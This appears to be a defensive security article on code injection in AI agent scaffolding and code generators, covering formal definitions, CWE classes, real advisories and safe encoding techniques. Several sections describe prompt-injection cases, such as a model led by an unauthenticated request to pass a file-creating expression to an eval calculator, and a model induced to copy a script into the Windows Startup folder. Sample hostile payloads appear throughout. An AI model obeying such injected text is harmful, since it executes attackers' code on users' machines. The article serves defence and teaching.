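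The value `stars` makes the filter `stars == stars`, which is true for every hotel. It passes the first test even though it has the same effect as `4 or True`. A developer could block this value by removing names from the policy, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that developers can tell which kinds of node are safe to permit. The same kind of node can also be data in one place and code in another. In SQL, a number is data in a comparison but part of the code when it sets the width of a column.

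The last row shows a weakness in Ray and Ligatti's definition, since `2 + 2` is harmless here. Their definition also requires an exact list of the language's values, which can be hard to draw up. For example, Python parses `-1` as a minus sign applied to `1`, so a strict reader would count a negative number as code. Ray and Ligatti concede that the older definitions may be preferable when a language's values are hard to define.

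### Partial strings, extra values and comments

Code generators often place text in part of a string, which causes trouble for Su and Wassermann's definition. This template builds a file name from two inputs:

```python
expression = f'filename == "{name}.{extension}"'
```

The inputs `hotels` and `csv` produce a comparison with `"hotels.csv"`. Neither input fills the whole string, so no node covers exactly `hotels` or exactly `csv`, and Su and Wassermann's definition counts the harmless expression as an attack. A docstring that opens with a fixed sentence and continues with a third party's description has the same problem. Su and Wassermann knew that some templates could produce only attacks under their definition, but said they had never come across one. Ray and Ligatti's definition handles both examples correctly, because all the untrusted characters end up inside a closed value.

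Their definition can miss a break-out, however. Suppose a filter limits a user to one city:

```python
expression = f'city in ("{city}",)'
```

If `city` is `Paris", "Rome`, the filter becomes `city in ("Paris", "Rome",)`. The input closes its string and adds a second one. Ray and Ligatti count a tuple of closed values as a value, so this is not code injection under their definition, but the user can now see hotels in Rome. An encoder for double-quoted strings prevents this too, so a developer who uses one doesn't need to know whether a particular input that breaks out of its string supplies code.

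Comments need special treatment under either definition. On a strict reading of Ray and Ligatti's definition, every description in a comment is an injection, even the harmless `Fewer than ten rooms`, because a comment is never part of a value. In a footnote, they suggest counting the characters of a comment as code only if they change the sequence of tokens. Under that rule, an ordinary description in one of Kiota's comments is not an injection, but a line break followed by a call to `print` is. Su and Wassermann's test needs a grammar that keeps comments, and Python's syntax trees leave them out.

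### What the definitions leave to the developer

Ray and Ligatti deliberately ignore what the programmer intended when they define code injection. A program that translates `x+y` from one language to another copies the plus sign into code, so they count this as code injection, although nobody would call it an attack. They compare this to memory safety, where a violation counts even if the programmer intended it. Su and Wassermann instead treat the fixed parts of the query and the list of permitted nodes as evidence of what the developer meant.

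A working definition for agent software can draw on both approaches. Ray and Ligatti's test identifies when untrusted text acts as code. This is a flaw if the developer meant the place where the text appears to hold a value, or a more limited kind of code than the text supplies.

Ray and Ligatti also prove a result for a simplified version of SQL. If a program always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query, and at least one such input produces a valid query, then there is also an input that injects code. The proof constructs the attack from the kind of value the input normally is. They say that the technique applies to other languages, which is a good reason to distrust any code that includes unchecked input, even if that input is usually harmless.

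Their main definition covers only characters that a program copies unchanged. If a program changes `exit` to `EXIT` and adds brackets, the resulting function call does not count as an injection under this definition, so they also offer a broader one that follows text through any computation. Agent software needs the broader definition because a language model may rephrase a web page before passing part of it to a tool.

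### The official weakness classes

Security records use a different system, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which the non-profit organisation MITRE assigns a number to each kind of software flaw. Five of its classes are relevant here:

| Class | Official name | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-94 | Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection') | Any program that builds code from outside input without proper protection |
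| CWE-95 | Improper Neutralization of Directives in Dynamically Evaluated Code ('Eval Injection') | A tool argument in an expression that the scaffolding passes to `eval` |
| CWE-96 | Improper Neutralization of Directives in Statically Saved Code ('Static Code Injection') | An API description in a generated client that a program later imports |
| CWE-116 | Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output | An escape function for strings, used on a comment |
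| CWE-1336 | Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine | A user's message that a template engine treats as a template |

GCVE's *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')* reproduces the definition of CWE-94, which covers input that could change the "syntax or behavior" of the intended code. The definition therefore includes `stars == stars`, a comparison whose form looks normal but whose result is wrong.

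CWE-96 describes most of the generator flaws better. According to MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Directives in Statically Saved Code ('Static Code Injection')*, it applies when a program inserts input into an executable resource, such as a library or configuration file, without neutralising code syntax. Kiota, Orval and the AgentCore CLI did this. CWE-116 covers encoding mistakes in any output language, so Orval's use of a string escape function in a comment fits both classes.

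Published vulnerability records do not always use the most specific class. CWE-96 is a subclass of CWE-94, and MITRE's *CWE-94* allows the broader label only in limited situations and after careful review. But NVD used CWE-94 for openapi-python-client, whose flaw was in generated files. Searching a vulnerability database for CWE-96 alone would miss such cases.

### When the whole input is code

In a break-out, an attacker's input escapes the string or comment that contains it. Some agent tools treat the entire input as code, so the attacker has no string or comment to escape.

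OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-47391, in PraisonAI's official example of an A2A server. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents send each other messages. The example gave its agent a calculator tool, `calculate(expression)`, which passed the model's text straight to `eval`. The server accepted connections on all of the machine's network addresses and required no login, so anyone who could reach it could ask the agent to calculate any Python expression.

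The advisory reports a local test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received an unauthenticated request containing an instruction to pass a particular expression to the calculator. The model did so, and the expression created a file on the server. The advisory says that not every A2A server is vulnerable. The attack needs a tool that can run code, and a server that requires an access token is not exposed in the same way.

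Ray and Ligatti's definition correctly classifies both `2 + 2` and a call to `print` as injections, because both contain code, but that doesn't help to repair a calculator. Su and Wassermann's definition is more useful. The input is the whole program, so one node always covers it, and a policy only has to specify which kinds of node to permit. A policy that permits numbers and arithmetic accepts `2 + 2` and rejects the function call. The advisory suggests much the same fix, replacing `eval` with a parser for arithmetic.

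Encoding the input as a string literal would make the calculator useless, because `eval` would return the text `2 + 2` instead of 4. The calculator has to accept a small language, and the developer's mistake was to accept all of Python. This is a code injection flaw even if the calculator is considered a tool for running code, because its docstring describes it only as calculating a mathematical expression.

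The advisory also recommends accepting only local connections by default and refusing to start a public server without a token. PraisonAI's list of dangerous tools didn't include `calculate`, so the advisory recommends that the framework assess tools by what they can do as well as by name. Version 4.6.40 fixed the flaw, which OSV scores 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-47391* assigns it both CWE-95 and CWE-306, missing authentication.

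Giskard Agents, a Python library for building agents, had a similar problem with chat messages. It uses the template engine Jinja2, which evaluates expressions between double braces. A developer would expect the method `chat(message)` to add a message to a conversation. According to OSV's *GHSA-frv4-x25r-588m* (2026), the method used the message as the source of a template, so an application that passed a user's text to it also evaluated any expressions in that text. This short program shows the difference between using text as a template and passing it to one:

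```python
from jinja2 import Environment

message = "A room for {{ 6 * 7 }} people, please."
env = Environment()

print(env.from_string(message).render())
print(env.from_string("{{ text }}").render(text=message))
```

It prints:

```text
A room for 42 people, please.
A room for {{ 6 * 7 }} people, please.
```

In the first case, the user writes the template, and Jinja2 does the multiplication. In the second, the developer writes a template with one placeholder, and Jinja2 inserts the message without parsing it for expressions. The library already offered the second method as `with_inputs`, which the advisory describes as safe.

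The flaw, CVE-2026-34172, belongs to CWE-1336 and has a severity score of 7.7. Versions 0.3.4 and 1.0.2b1 fixed it by switching to Jinja2's sandboxed environment, which blocks attributes whose names start with an underscore and so closes the known route from a template to the operating system. As the advisory describes the fix, though, the message is still used as a template and a user's double braces can still change its text, so developers should pass user text through `with_inputs`.

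### A harmful value that is not code

A string can do serious damage even if it stays inside its quotation marks. Microsoft's agent framework, Semantic Kernel, had such a flaw in its version for .NET, a software platform for languages such as C#. The framework can run Python programs in an isolated cloud environment, and its `DownloadFileAsync` function copies files from there to the machine running the agent. Microsoft explains that someone accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose `localFilePath`, which sets where the file is saved.

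The framework didn't restrict the destination path, so an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write a script in the isolated environment and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, which holds programs that run when a user signs in. The attacker's script runs, but the path is only ever treated as a string. An encoder would have preserved the path exactly, so encoding wouldn't have prevented the attack.

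Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, this is not code injection, because the path is a closed value. In their simpler example, someone enters `TRUE` where a query expects a password. The database may report an error and the application may fail, but the input has supplied only a value. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) accordingly lists the Semantic Kernel flaw under CWE-22, path traversal. It rates the severity at 9.9, so a flaw can be very dangerous without being code injection.

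The fix has to check where the path leads. In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check for developers who call it themselves. The check works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted directories, because a path can start in a permitted directory and use `..` to leave it. For users who couldn't upgrade, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* suggests a filter that checks `localFilePath` against an allowlist before each upload or download. Uploads needed protection because the upload function could copy any local file, including files containing passwords and keys, into the isolated environment.

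### Prompt injection

In both prompt injection and code injection, text that should be data acts as an instruction. The main difference is that Python, unlike a prompt, has an exact rule for where data ends, so a developer can write an encoder that is correct for every possible value.

A language model's input has no such rule. A developer can put a web page between two markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but this request is itself text for the model to interpret. Some chat formats use special markers that a user can't type to show exactly where the system's text and the user's text start and end, yet the model may still follow an instruction in the wrong part. Su and Wassermann's test needs a syntax tree, so it can't be applied to a prompt. Training and filters can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but no known way of rewriting a web page guarantees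 that a model will treat it only as data.

Prompt injection can lead to code injection when the model passes a harmful argument to a tool like PraisonAI's calculator. Developers can prevent this more reliably in the tool than in the model, because a calculator that parses only arithmetic will reject a function call no matter how the attacker persuaded the model to send it.

Code injection can also lead to prompt injection. Code that runs inside the scaffolding can change the system prompt, a tool's description or the results the model receives. The attacker can then add instructions to every later request to the model, even after the original web page or message is gone.

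Microsoft advises against treating a model as a security boundary and recommends monitoring both the model and the agent's host. Filters at the model can look for malicious requests, while software on the host can look for their effects, such as an agent suddenly starting a command line or writing a script to a startup folder. Monitoring the host is especially useful for detecting code injected through an API description, because that code can run without any suspicious message reaching the model.

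## How to write untrusted values into code safely

A generated program can read an untrusted value at run time, so that the value never appears in its source code. If that isn't practical, the generator has to encode the value or assemble the code in a way that keeps values and instructions separate. These methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to get right.

### Keep the value out of the code

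An agent's description can go into a JSON file, which the Python settings file then reads:

```python
import json

LOADER = '''import json
from pathlib import Path

_path = Path(__file__).with_name("agent_config.json")
DESCRIPTION = json.loads(_path.read_text(encoding="utf-8"))["description"]
'''

def write_agent_file(description):
    with open("agent_config.json", "w", encoding="utf-8") as file:
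        json.dump({"description": description}, file)
    with open("agent_config.py", "w", encoding="utf-8") as file:
        file.write(LOADER)
```

`LOADER` is the same for every agent, so no description can change it. JSON has no syntax for running code, so a JSON parser only builds values such as strings, numbers and lists.

Scaffolding that starts a new script for each tool call can do the same. It keeps one fixed script and sends the arguments through standard input:

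```python
subprocess.run(
    [sys.executable, "run_search.py"],
    input=json.dumps({"city": city}),
    text=True,
)
```

The script gets the city with `json.load(sys.stdin)["city"]`, and a hostile city name is just a city with no hotels.

The data format must not allow code to run when the data is loaded. Python's `pickle` format does, so using it would allow code injection again. The program should also check that it received a string, because JSON allows a list or an object in the same place.

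The main drawback of storing untrusted values in a data file is that some text needs to be in the source code. Many editors read docstrings from a source file without importing it, so descriptions stored in JSON wouldn't appear when a developer hovers over a function. Class names, types and import lines are part of the program's structure, so a data file can't easily supply them.

### Encode the value for its context

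In Python, `repr` turns a string into a complete literal. An f-string applies it to a value marked with `!r`:

```python
source = f'DESCRIPTION = {description!r}\n'
```

The template has no quotation marks around the gap, because `repr` supplies them. The description that broke out of the original generator now produces one harmless assignment:

```python
DESCRIPTION = 'Finds hotels."; print("hello") #'
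```

`repr` used single quotes here because the value contains only double quotes. If a value contains both kinds, `repr` escapes the single quotes. It also doubles backslashes and writes line breaks as escape sequences.

It fails when the template already has quotation marks. A developer might add `!r` to the gap in an existing docstring:

```python
source = f'"""{description!r}"""\n'
```

With the description `Compares prices."""; print("hello") #`, the generated file contains this line, which prints `hello`:

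```python
"""'Compares prices."""; print("hello") #'"""
```

`repr` didn't escape the double quotes because it had enclosed the string in single quotes. Deleting the triple quotes from the template fixes this. Python accepts any ordinary string literal as a docstring if it is the first statement in a module, class or function, so the output of `repr` needs no extra quotes around it.

`repr` also works in a Python comment, where quotation marks have no effect, because its output never contains a line break. It escapes vertical tabs and form feeds too. These don't end a Python comment, but Python's `splitlines` method treats them as line breaks, so a formatter that uses `splitlines` could turn them into real ones. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3566* (2026), before writing certain comments, datamodel-code-generator now replaces both characters with line feeds and starts each new line with a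 hash sign.

`repr` is not guaranteed to return a literal for values other than strings. It writes an infinite number as `inf`, which Python reads as a name, and an object's class can define `repr` to return any string. A code generator should therefore check that `type(value) is str` before relying on `repr`.

For JavaScript, the usual encoder is `JSON.stringify`, again with no quotation marks in the template:

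```javascript
const source = 'export const description = ' + JSON.stringify(value) + ';\n';
```

Between backticks it fails, because it leaves `${` alone. If the value is `${console.log(42)}`, a template that puts the encoded value straight into a template literal produces this line, which prints 42:

```javascript
export const label = `Agent: "${console.log(42)}"`;
```

A generator that has to keep the backticks can put the encoded string inside a placeholder of its own. JavaScript reads the contents of a placeholder as an expression, and in an expression the output of `JSON.stringify` is an ordinary string:

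```javascript
export const label = `Agent: ${"${console.log(42)}"}`;
```

This prints nothing, and the label contains the attacker's text exactly as written.

Generated JavaScript can also end up inside an HTML page, which has its own delimiters. A browser looks for `</script>` before it parses the JavaScript, so this sequence ends the script even inside a string, and the rest of the value can open a new script. CodeQL's *Improper code sanitization* describes a rule that finds code with this mistake. Its recommended repair runs after `JSON.stringify` and replaces characters such as `<` with escapes like `\u003C`, which JavaScript turns back into the original character. This replacement must not change existing backslashes, because `JSON.stringify` has already doubled them.

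### JSON is not quite Python

Python's `json.dumps` does the same job as `JSON.stringify`, and its output looks so much like Python that developers sometimes put it in a Python file. For plain English text this works. It goes wrong for characters outside Unicode's basic plane, the first 65,536 positions, which leave out most emoji. By default, `json.dumps` writes the hotel emoji, 🏨, as two escapes:

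```python
NAME = "\ud83c\udfe8"
```

JSON can write an emoji as two escape codes, which JSON and JavaScript read together as one character. Python reads them as two separate characters, neither of which is valid alone, and raises an error when the program tries to save the name as UTF-8. No injected code can run, but a hotel with an emoji in its name can crash the program. Using `repr` to write the name into the code avoids the problem.

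The syntax for structured data also differs between languages. JSON uses `true` and `null` where Python needs `True` and `None`. JavaScript accepts nearly all JSON as source code, but a `__proto__` key in an object literal sets the object from which the new one inherits. An attacker could use this to give a settings object properties that it doesn't appear to have.

A generator can avoid all of this by writing the JSON as a string and having the generated program parse it:

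```python
source = f'import json\nSETTINGS = json.loads({json.dumps(settings)!r})\n'
```

`json.dumps` encodes the data as JSON, and `repr` encodes that text as a Python string. The JavaScript version calls `JSON.stringify` twice and puts the result inside `JSON.parse(...)`.

### Build a syntax tree and print it

A generator can also skip the template and build the program as a syntax tree. Python's `ast.unparse` then prints the tree as source code. This version of the earlier wrapper generator parses a fixed function and replaces parts of it:

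```python
import ast

def write_wrapper(name, description):
    tree = ast.parse(
        "def placeholder(**arguments):\n"
        "    'placeholder'\n"
        "    return call_tool('placeholder', arguments)\n"
    )
    function = tree.body[0]
    function.name = name
    function.body[0].value = ast.Constant(description)
    function.body[1].value.args[0] = ast.Constant(name)
    return ast.unparse(tree) + "\n"
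```

The description is safe because `ast.unparse` encodes constants. If the description contains three double quotes, `ast.unparse` delimits it with three single quotes. If it contains both kinds of triple quotes, `ast.unparse` escapes them.

`ast.unparse` does not escape names. Suppose a hostile MCP server again names its tool `search(city=print('hello'), **arguments): #`. `ast.unparse` produces the same function as string formatting did, and evaluating its default value on import again prints `hello`.

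The grammar in the Python documentation has separate types for identifiers and constants, but in a Python program both arrive as ordinary strings, and `ast.unparse` prints an identifier exactly as it finds it. The generator has to check names itself:

```python
import keyword

def check_name(name):
    if not name.isidentifier() or keyword.iskeyword(name):
        raise ValueError(f"not a usable name: {name!r}")
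    return name
```

Both tests are necessary, because `"class".isidentifier()` is true although Python doesn't allow a function called `class`.

A valid name can still do harm. A server could call its tool `call_tool`, and the wrapper would replace the function that all the other wrappers use. Adding a fixed prefix, such as `tool_`, prevents most collisions. Having the generator number the functions and keep the server's name only as a string is safer still. That also helps with legitimate tool names such as `search-hotels`, which contain a character that Python doesn't allow in a name.

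`ast.unparse` has some smaller limits. It can't print comments, because syntax trees don't contain them. *bpo-38870* added a warning to Python's documentation that a highly complex expression causes a `RecursionError`. BTaskaya (2020) pointed out that printing a tree and parsing the result doesn't always give an equivalent tree. For example, if a constant holds a tuple, Python's parser reads it back as a tuple of separate constants. A generator that puts only plain strings and numbers in constants avoids this problem.

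### Templates that keep code and values apart

Syntax trees are tedious to write by hand, and the code that builds one looks nothing like the code it produces. A typed template looks like string formatting, but it passes the fixed code and the inserted values to the encoder separately.

Ajv, a JavaScript library that checks data against JSON schemas, works this way. It turns each schema, which may come from an untrusted source, into a JavaScript function. According to Ajv's *Code generation design*, versions before 7 used an ordinary template engine. The project had patched every known problem, but untrusted schemas still carried a risk of code execution, which was one reason the project changed the design.

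The newer generator uses JavaScript's tagged templates, in which a function receives the fixed text and the values as separate arguments. The function is called `_`:

```typescript
gen.if(_`${count} > ${limit}`, whenGreater)
```

If `limit` is the number 0, the generated condition is `count > 0`. If a hostile schema supplies the string `0 || console.log(42)` instead, `_` puts it in quotation marks:

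```javascript
if (count > "0 || console.log(42)")
```

The comparison is useless, but it runs no injected code. Ajv inserts only two kinds of value as code, without quotation marks. One is the result of another tagged template, which has the type `_Code`. The other is a `Name`, which must be a valid identifier, a check that `ast.unparse` doesn't make.

The methods that collect finished code, such as `gen.if`, accept only `_Code`, but TypeScript enforces this during type checking, not at runtime. According to Ajv, a developer who extends the library in plain JavaScript can still pass an unsafe string to these methods.

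Python 3.14 added a similar feature called template strings, or t-strings. Python's proposal for them, PEP 750, gives as a motive that f-strings offer no way to intercept values before they become part of the final string. A t-string produces a `Template` object, and a function written by the developer turns it into text:

```python
from string.templatelib import Interpolation, Template

def render_code(template):
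    if not isinstance(template, Template):
        raise TypeError("render_code needs a t-string")
    parts = []
    for part in template:
        if not isinstance(part, Interpolation):
            parts.append(part)
        elif type(part.value) is not str:
            raise TypeError("only plain strings can be inserted")
        elif part.format_spec == "name":
            parts.append(check_name(part.value))
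        else:
            parts.append(repr(part.value))
    return "".join(parts)
```

Fixed text passes through unchanged, and `repr` encodes each value unless the template marks it as a name. The wrapper generator then fits in one readable call:

```python
source = render_code(
    t"def {name:name}(**arguments):\n"
    t"    {description}\n"
    t"    return call_tool({name}, arguments)\n"
)
```

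The first check in `render_code` catches the easy mistake of typing `f` instead of `t`. Without it, the loop would go through the finished string one character at a time, treat every character as fixed code and return the unsafe source without raising an error.

T-strings provide no protection by themselves. The programmer has to call a function that processes the values, as mathspp's *t-strings need processing* stresses, and snarky.ca's *Unravelling t-strings* starts with a function that renders a t-string just as an f-string would. `render_code` also doesn't check the text around a gap. If a developer writes `t'DESCRIPTION = "{description}"\n'`, `render_code` puts the output of `repr` between the existing quotation marks, with the same result as in the docstring. Ajv's `_` should fail in the same way, since it also adds quotation marks.

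### When the gap needs code

Some values are supposed to be code, such as a type or the path of a class to import. Putting them in quotation marks would make them useless, so the generator has to restrict which code it accepts.

datamodel-code-generator lets a schema choose the Python type of a field through an extension called `x-python-type`. In versions 0.51.0 to 0.60.1, the generator copied this text into the field's annotation after one partial clean-up. The code in OSV's record, PYSEC-2026-3562, amounts to something like this:

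```python
def clean_type(value):
    prefix = value.split("[", maxsplit=1)[0]
    if "." in prefix:
        return prefix.rsplit(".", 1)[-1] + value[len(prefix):]
    return value
```

The function shortens `decimal.Decimal` to `Decimal`, and its purpose was probably to tidy names, not to stop attacks. It looks for a dot only in the text before the first square bracket. This has an accidental effect on hostile values. `int; print("3.14")` contains a dot and no bracket, so the function cuts it down to `14")`, which doesn't parse. An early bracket avoids that:

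```text
list[int]; print("3.14")
```

The text before the bracket is `list`, which contains no dot, so the function returns the whole value:

```python
class Hotel(BaseModel):
    rooms: list[int]; print("3.14")
```

Injected code without a dot, such as `print("hello")`, doesn't need the bracket in this simplified version. When the function shortens a name, it keeps everything from the bracket onwards, including any injected statement.

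Version 0.60.2 replaced the guesswork with a parser. It parses the value as a single expression and accepts it only if the syntax tree has the shape of a type. This smaller version uses the same idea:

```python
ALLOWED = (
    ast.Expression, ast.Name, ast.Attribute, ast.Load, ast.Subscript,
    ast.Tuple, ast.List, ast.BinOp, ast.BitOr,
)

def check_type(text):
    tree = ast.parse(text, mode="eval")
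    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and node.value in (None, ...):
            continue
        if not isinstance(node, ALLOWED):
            raise ValueError(f"not a type: {text!r}")
    return ast.unparse(tree)
```

`list[int] | None` passes the check. `list[int]; print("hello")` causes a syntax error, because the `eval` mode of `ast.parse` allows only one expression. `print("hello")` is a valid expression, but it fails because function calls aren't on the allowlist.

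The function returns the printed tree, not the original text. A value like `int #` parses as `int` because the parser ignores the comment, but if the original text were inserted into the generated file, the hash sign would comment out the rest of the template's line.

`check_type` allows only the constants `None` and `...`, as in `tuple[int, ...]`. It rejects strings because Pydantic would evaluate the text inside them, so `list["print('hello')"]` would print `hello`. The project's own check also accepts "safe literal values" where annotation syntax allows them. This lets a schema use types that list their permitted strings, but it takes more care to implement correctly.

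When only a few values are valid, a short allowlist is simpler than a parser. The same tool now uses one for `default_factory`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3555* (2026) shows that the code for dataclasses had applied `repr` to every setting except this one, which it deliberately skipped because `repr` would have turned the function name into a string. The fix accepts `dict`, `list` and `set`, and stops with an error for anything else.

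### Names with dots in them

Import lines need a check for names that contain dots. A schema can tell datamodel-code-generator to import an existing class, such as `decimal.Decimal`, through the extensions `x-python-import` and `customTypePath`. The tool split the path at its dots and left every other character unchanged. In simplified form:

```python
def import_line(path):
    module, name = path.rsplit(".", 1)
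    return f"from {module} import {name}\n"
```

If the path is `os.getcwd`, followed by a line break and `print("hello")`, the result is two statements:

```python
from os import getcwd
print("hello")
```

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3557* (2026) notes that the injected statement can't contain a dot, because the tool would split the path there. That is a weak restriction, since many of Python's built-in functions work without one. Version 0.64.0 fixed the flaw by requiring each part of the path to be an identifier:

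```python
def check_path(path):
    for part in path.split("."):
        check_name(part)
    return path
```

This stops the path from adding a statement, but whoever writes the schema still chooses which module the generated file imports, and importing a module runs its code. For example, the path `this.s` passes the check and makes the generated file import `this`, a standard Python module that prints a short text about Python's design. An attacker would need a more useful module already installed on the victim's machine. A generator that handles strangers' schemas can prevent such imports by allowing only modules from a fixed list.

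### Does repairing one field at a time work?

datamodel-code-generator's maintainers have fixed code injection in one field after another, which makes the project a good test of that approach. The first flaw in the series became public in June 2025. Aikido's *datamodel-code-generator is vulnerable to Code Injection* (2025) attributes it to line breaks in the header that the tool writes at the top of each file, and Snyk's *datamodel-code-generator@0.28.4 vulnerabilities* adds that the text came from file names. Linux and macOS allow a line break in a file name, so even this text could end a comment.

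| Fixed in | Text from outside | Where the tool wrote it | First affected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31.2 | File name | Header comment | 0.17.2 |
| 0.60.1 | Description of a GraphQL union | Comment | 0.25.0 |
| 0.60.2 | `comment` in extra template data | Comment | 0.14.1 |
| 0.60.2 | `default_factory` | Expression | 0.17.0 |
| 0.60.2 | `x-python-type` | Type annotation | 0.51.0 |
| 0.60.2 | `validators` | Decorator and import line | 0.52.1 |
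| 0.64.0 | `x-python-import`, `customTypePath` | Import line | 0.11.6 |
| 0.70.0 | `customBasePath` | Import line | Not known |

Each fix seems to have worked for the field it covered, since no later advisory revisits an earlier one. But the same mistake kept appearing in neighbouring fields. In version 0.60.1, for example, the maintainers applied `comment_safe` to union descriptions but not to the `comment` setting, which had the same flaw.

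The import lines are the clearest case. OSV's record of the validators flaw identifies a shared function, `Import.from_full_path`, as a second way to inject code. Version 0.60.2 checked validator paths before they reached that function but left the function unchanged, so `x-python-import` and `customTypePath` could still pass line breaks through it. The advisory on those two suggested checking their values, rejecting bad paths inside the shared function, or both. According to SecureLayer7, the fix in 0.64.0 again checked values before they reached the function. OSV's *CVE-2026-63720* (2026) then reported the same kind of flaw in `customBasePath`. Its injected code also had to avoid dots, which suggests the value went through the same function.

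The length of the list doesn't show that this tool is worse than others, because other generators may not have been examined as closely. OSV and its related records credit one researcher, Hamza Haroon, with all six flaws fixed from 0.60.1 to 0.64.0. VulnCheck's *datamodel-code-generator Code Injection via Unvalidated customBasePath Schema Field* credits the last flaw on the list to Rahul Karne, so Haroon's earlier search hadn't found everything.

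The eight advisories involve only five kinds of place in the generated code: comments, import lines, decorator arguments, annotations and default factories. A check inside the function that writes each kind would probably have prevented all eight. New fields would then be checked automatically, whereas with checks on individual fields, somebody has to remember to add one each time. Orval's repeated flaws also suggest that the checks belong in these functions.

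Developers need version 0.70.0 or later of the tool to get all of these fixes. The advisory on import paths lists several of the earlier fixes under 0.61.0, but NewReleases and the other OSV records list them under 0.60.1 and 0.60.2.

### A test for break-outs

A value that stays a value can't change the structure of the program around it. A developer can test this by generating the code twice, once with a plain value and once with a hostile one, and comparing the syntax trees. The strings will differ, so the test first replaces every constant with the name of its type:

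```python
import ast

class Blank(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def visit_Constant(self, node):
        return ast.Constant(type(node.value).__name__)

def shape(source):
    return ast.dump(Blank().visit(ast.parse(source)))

def same_shape(generate, hostile):
    return shape(generate("plain")) == shape(generate(hostile))
```

`ast.parse` doesn't run the generated code, so the test is safe even when the injection works. If the hostile value produces invalid Python, `ast.parse` raises an error, which also counts as a failure.

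Here are three generators to test:

```python
def spliced(text):
    return f'DESCRIPTION = "{text}"\n'

def quotes_escaped(text):
    safe = text.replace('"', '\\"')
    return f'DESCRIPTION = "{safe}"\n'

def encoded(text):
    return f'DESCRIPTION = {text!r}\n'
```

`same_shape` gives these results:

| Hostile value | `spliced` | `quotes_escaped` | `encoded` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Finds hotels."; print("hello") #` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
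| `Finds hotels.\"; print('hello') #` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `Finds" "hotels` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The first value adds a function call to the output of `spliced`, so the trees differ. The second doesn't add one there, because its backslash escapes the quote, but it does break out of the string in the generator that escapes only quotes. A useful set of hostile values therefore has at least one value for each delimiter in the generated language, with and without a backslash before it, and one for each kind of line break.

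`spliced` shouldn't pass with the last value. The output is `DESCRIPTION = "Finds" "hotels"`, and Python joins neighbouring strings into one constant, so the value has left its string without changing the tree. A second test catches this by looking for the original value among the constants:

```python
def keeps_value(generate, value):
    return any(
        isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and node.value == value
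        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(generate(value)))
    )
```

`spliced` fails this test with all three values, and `encoded` passes with all three. The second test doesn't apply to comments, because they aren't in the tree. The first test still does, because text that escapes from a comment and becomes code adds to the tree.

Neither test suits a field that is meant to change the program's structure, such as `x-python-type`. For such a field, the test should check that the generator rejects hostile text and accepts a list of ordinary types. JavaScript generators need a JavaScript parser for the comparison, and the test has to blank the fixed text of template literals as well as the constants.

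The comparison is most useful on a whole generator. A test can take a complete schema, put each hostile value into one text field at a time, and require the generator to either reject the schema or produce a tree of the same shape. A line break followed by `print("hello")` in `customTypePath` would have exposed that flaw even if nobody suspected the field. But the test covers only the fields in its schema, so the list of fields should come from the generator's source code. A schema written from typical examples could easily have left out `customTypePath`, which had been vulnerable since version 0.11.6.

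## What guards on eval and exec can and cannot stop

A program that calls `eval` or `exec` can check the text just before running it, or limit what the running code can access. These guards help when an encoder is missing or wrong.

### Accepting only values

The strictest guard for Python expressions is to replace `eval` with `ast.literal_eval`, which parses the text and builds a value from the syntax tree without running anything. It accepts strings, numbers, `True`, `False` and `None`, along with lists, tuples, dictionaries and sets made of them. It raises an error for variables, function calls and nearly all arithmetic.

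`ast.literal_eval` can replace `eval` if the program needs only a value, for example to turn the text `['Paris', 'Rome']` into a list. It can't replace `eval` in a calculator, because it rejects `2 + 2`, or in a search filter, which has to compare values.

The program should also pass the untrusted text to `literal_eval` whole. If it first inserts a city name into the text of a list, the name can still close its string and add a second one, and `literal_eval` will accept the result because it contains only values. Very large or deeply nested input can also crash the interpreter, and Python's documentation warns that even a fairly small string can do so by exhausting memory or the stack.

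### Removing the built-in functions

Python's built-in functions include `print`, `open` and `__import__`, which loads modules. The second argument of `eval` is a dictionary of the names that the expression can use, and Python looks for the built-ins there under the key `__builtins__`. If the key is missing, Python adds it, so `eval('print("hello")', {})` still prints `hello`. To remove the built-ins, a developer has to set the key to an empty dictionary, as in `{"__builtins__": {}}`.

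| Expression | `eval` | `eval` with emptied built-ins | `ast.literal_eval` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `['Paris', 'Rome']` | A list | A list | A list |
| `2 + 2` | 4 | 4 | Error |
| `len("Paris")` | 5 | Error | Error |
| `print("hello")` | Prints `hello` | Error | Error |
| `"hello".upper()` | `HELLO` | `HELLO` | Error |

`"hello".upper()` still works because the dictionary controls only which names an expression can look up. Every Python value also has attributes, and these lead to other objects, including some that can load modules. Emptying the built-ins therefore doesn't stop code from reaching dangerous functions through attributes, and it takes harmless functions such as `len` away from legitimate expressions. Semgrep, in its guide to preventing code injection, tells developers not to rely on this trick with either `eval` or `exec`.

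### Checking the syntax tree

A program can also parse the text into a syntax tree and check every node before running it. A blocklist rejects particular names or kinds of node, so it works only if the developer has thought of every dangerous name on every object the expression can reach. An allowlist rejects everything except the kinds of node the program needs, and works only if those are harmless in any combination. A gap in a blocklist silently lets an attack through, while a gap in an allowlist blocks a legitimate expression, so the developer is likely to hear about it.

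Function calls are the difficult part of an allowlist. The *safe eval* function in an old version of Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, accepts only listed kinds of node and, inside a call, rejects any built-in function that the developers haven't approved. kwutil, a Python utility library, compares the name in a call such as `len(city)` with a list of permitted functions. It doesn't do this for a method call such as `city.lower()`, so the safety of that call depends on how kwutil checks attributes.

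A check of the syntax tree can also miss attribute accesses. The expression `"{0.city}".format(hotel)` reads the hotel's `city` attribute, but `city` appears in the tree only inside a string, so a check for forbidden attribute names would find only `format`. An allowlist for calls therefore has to cover methods too.

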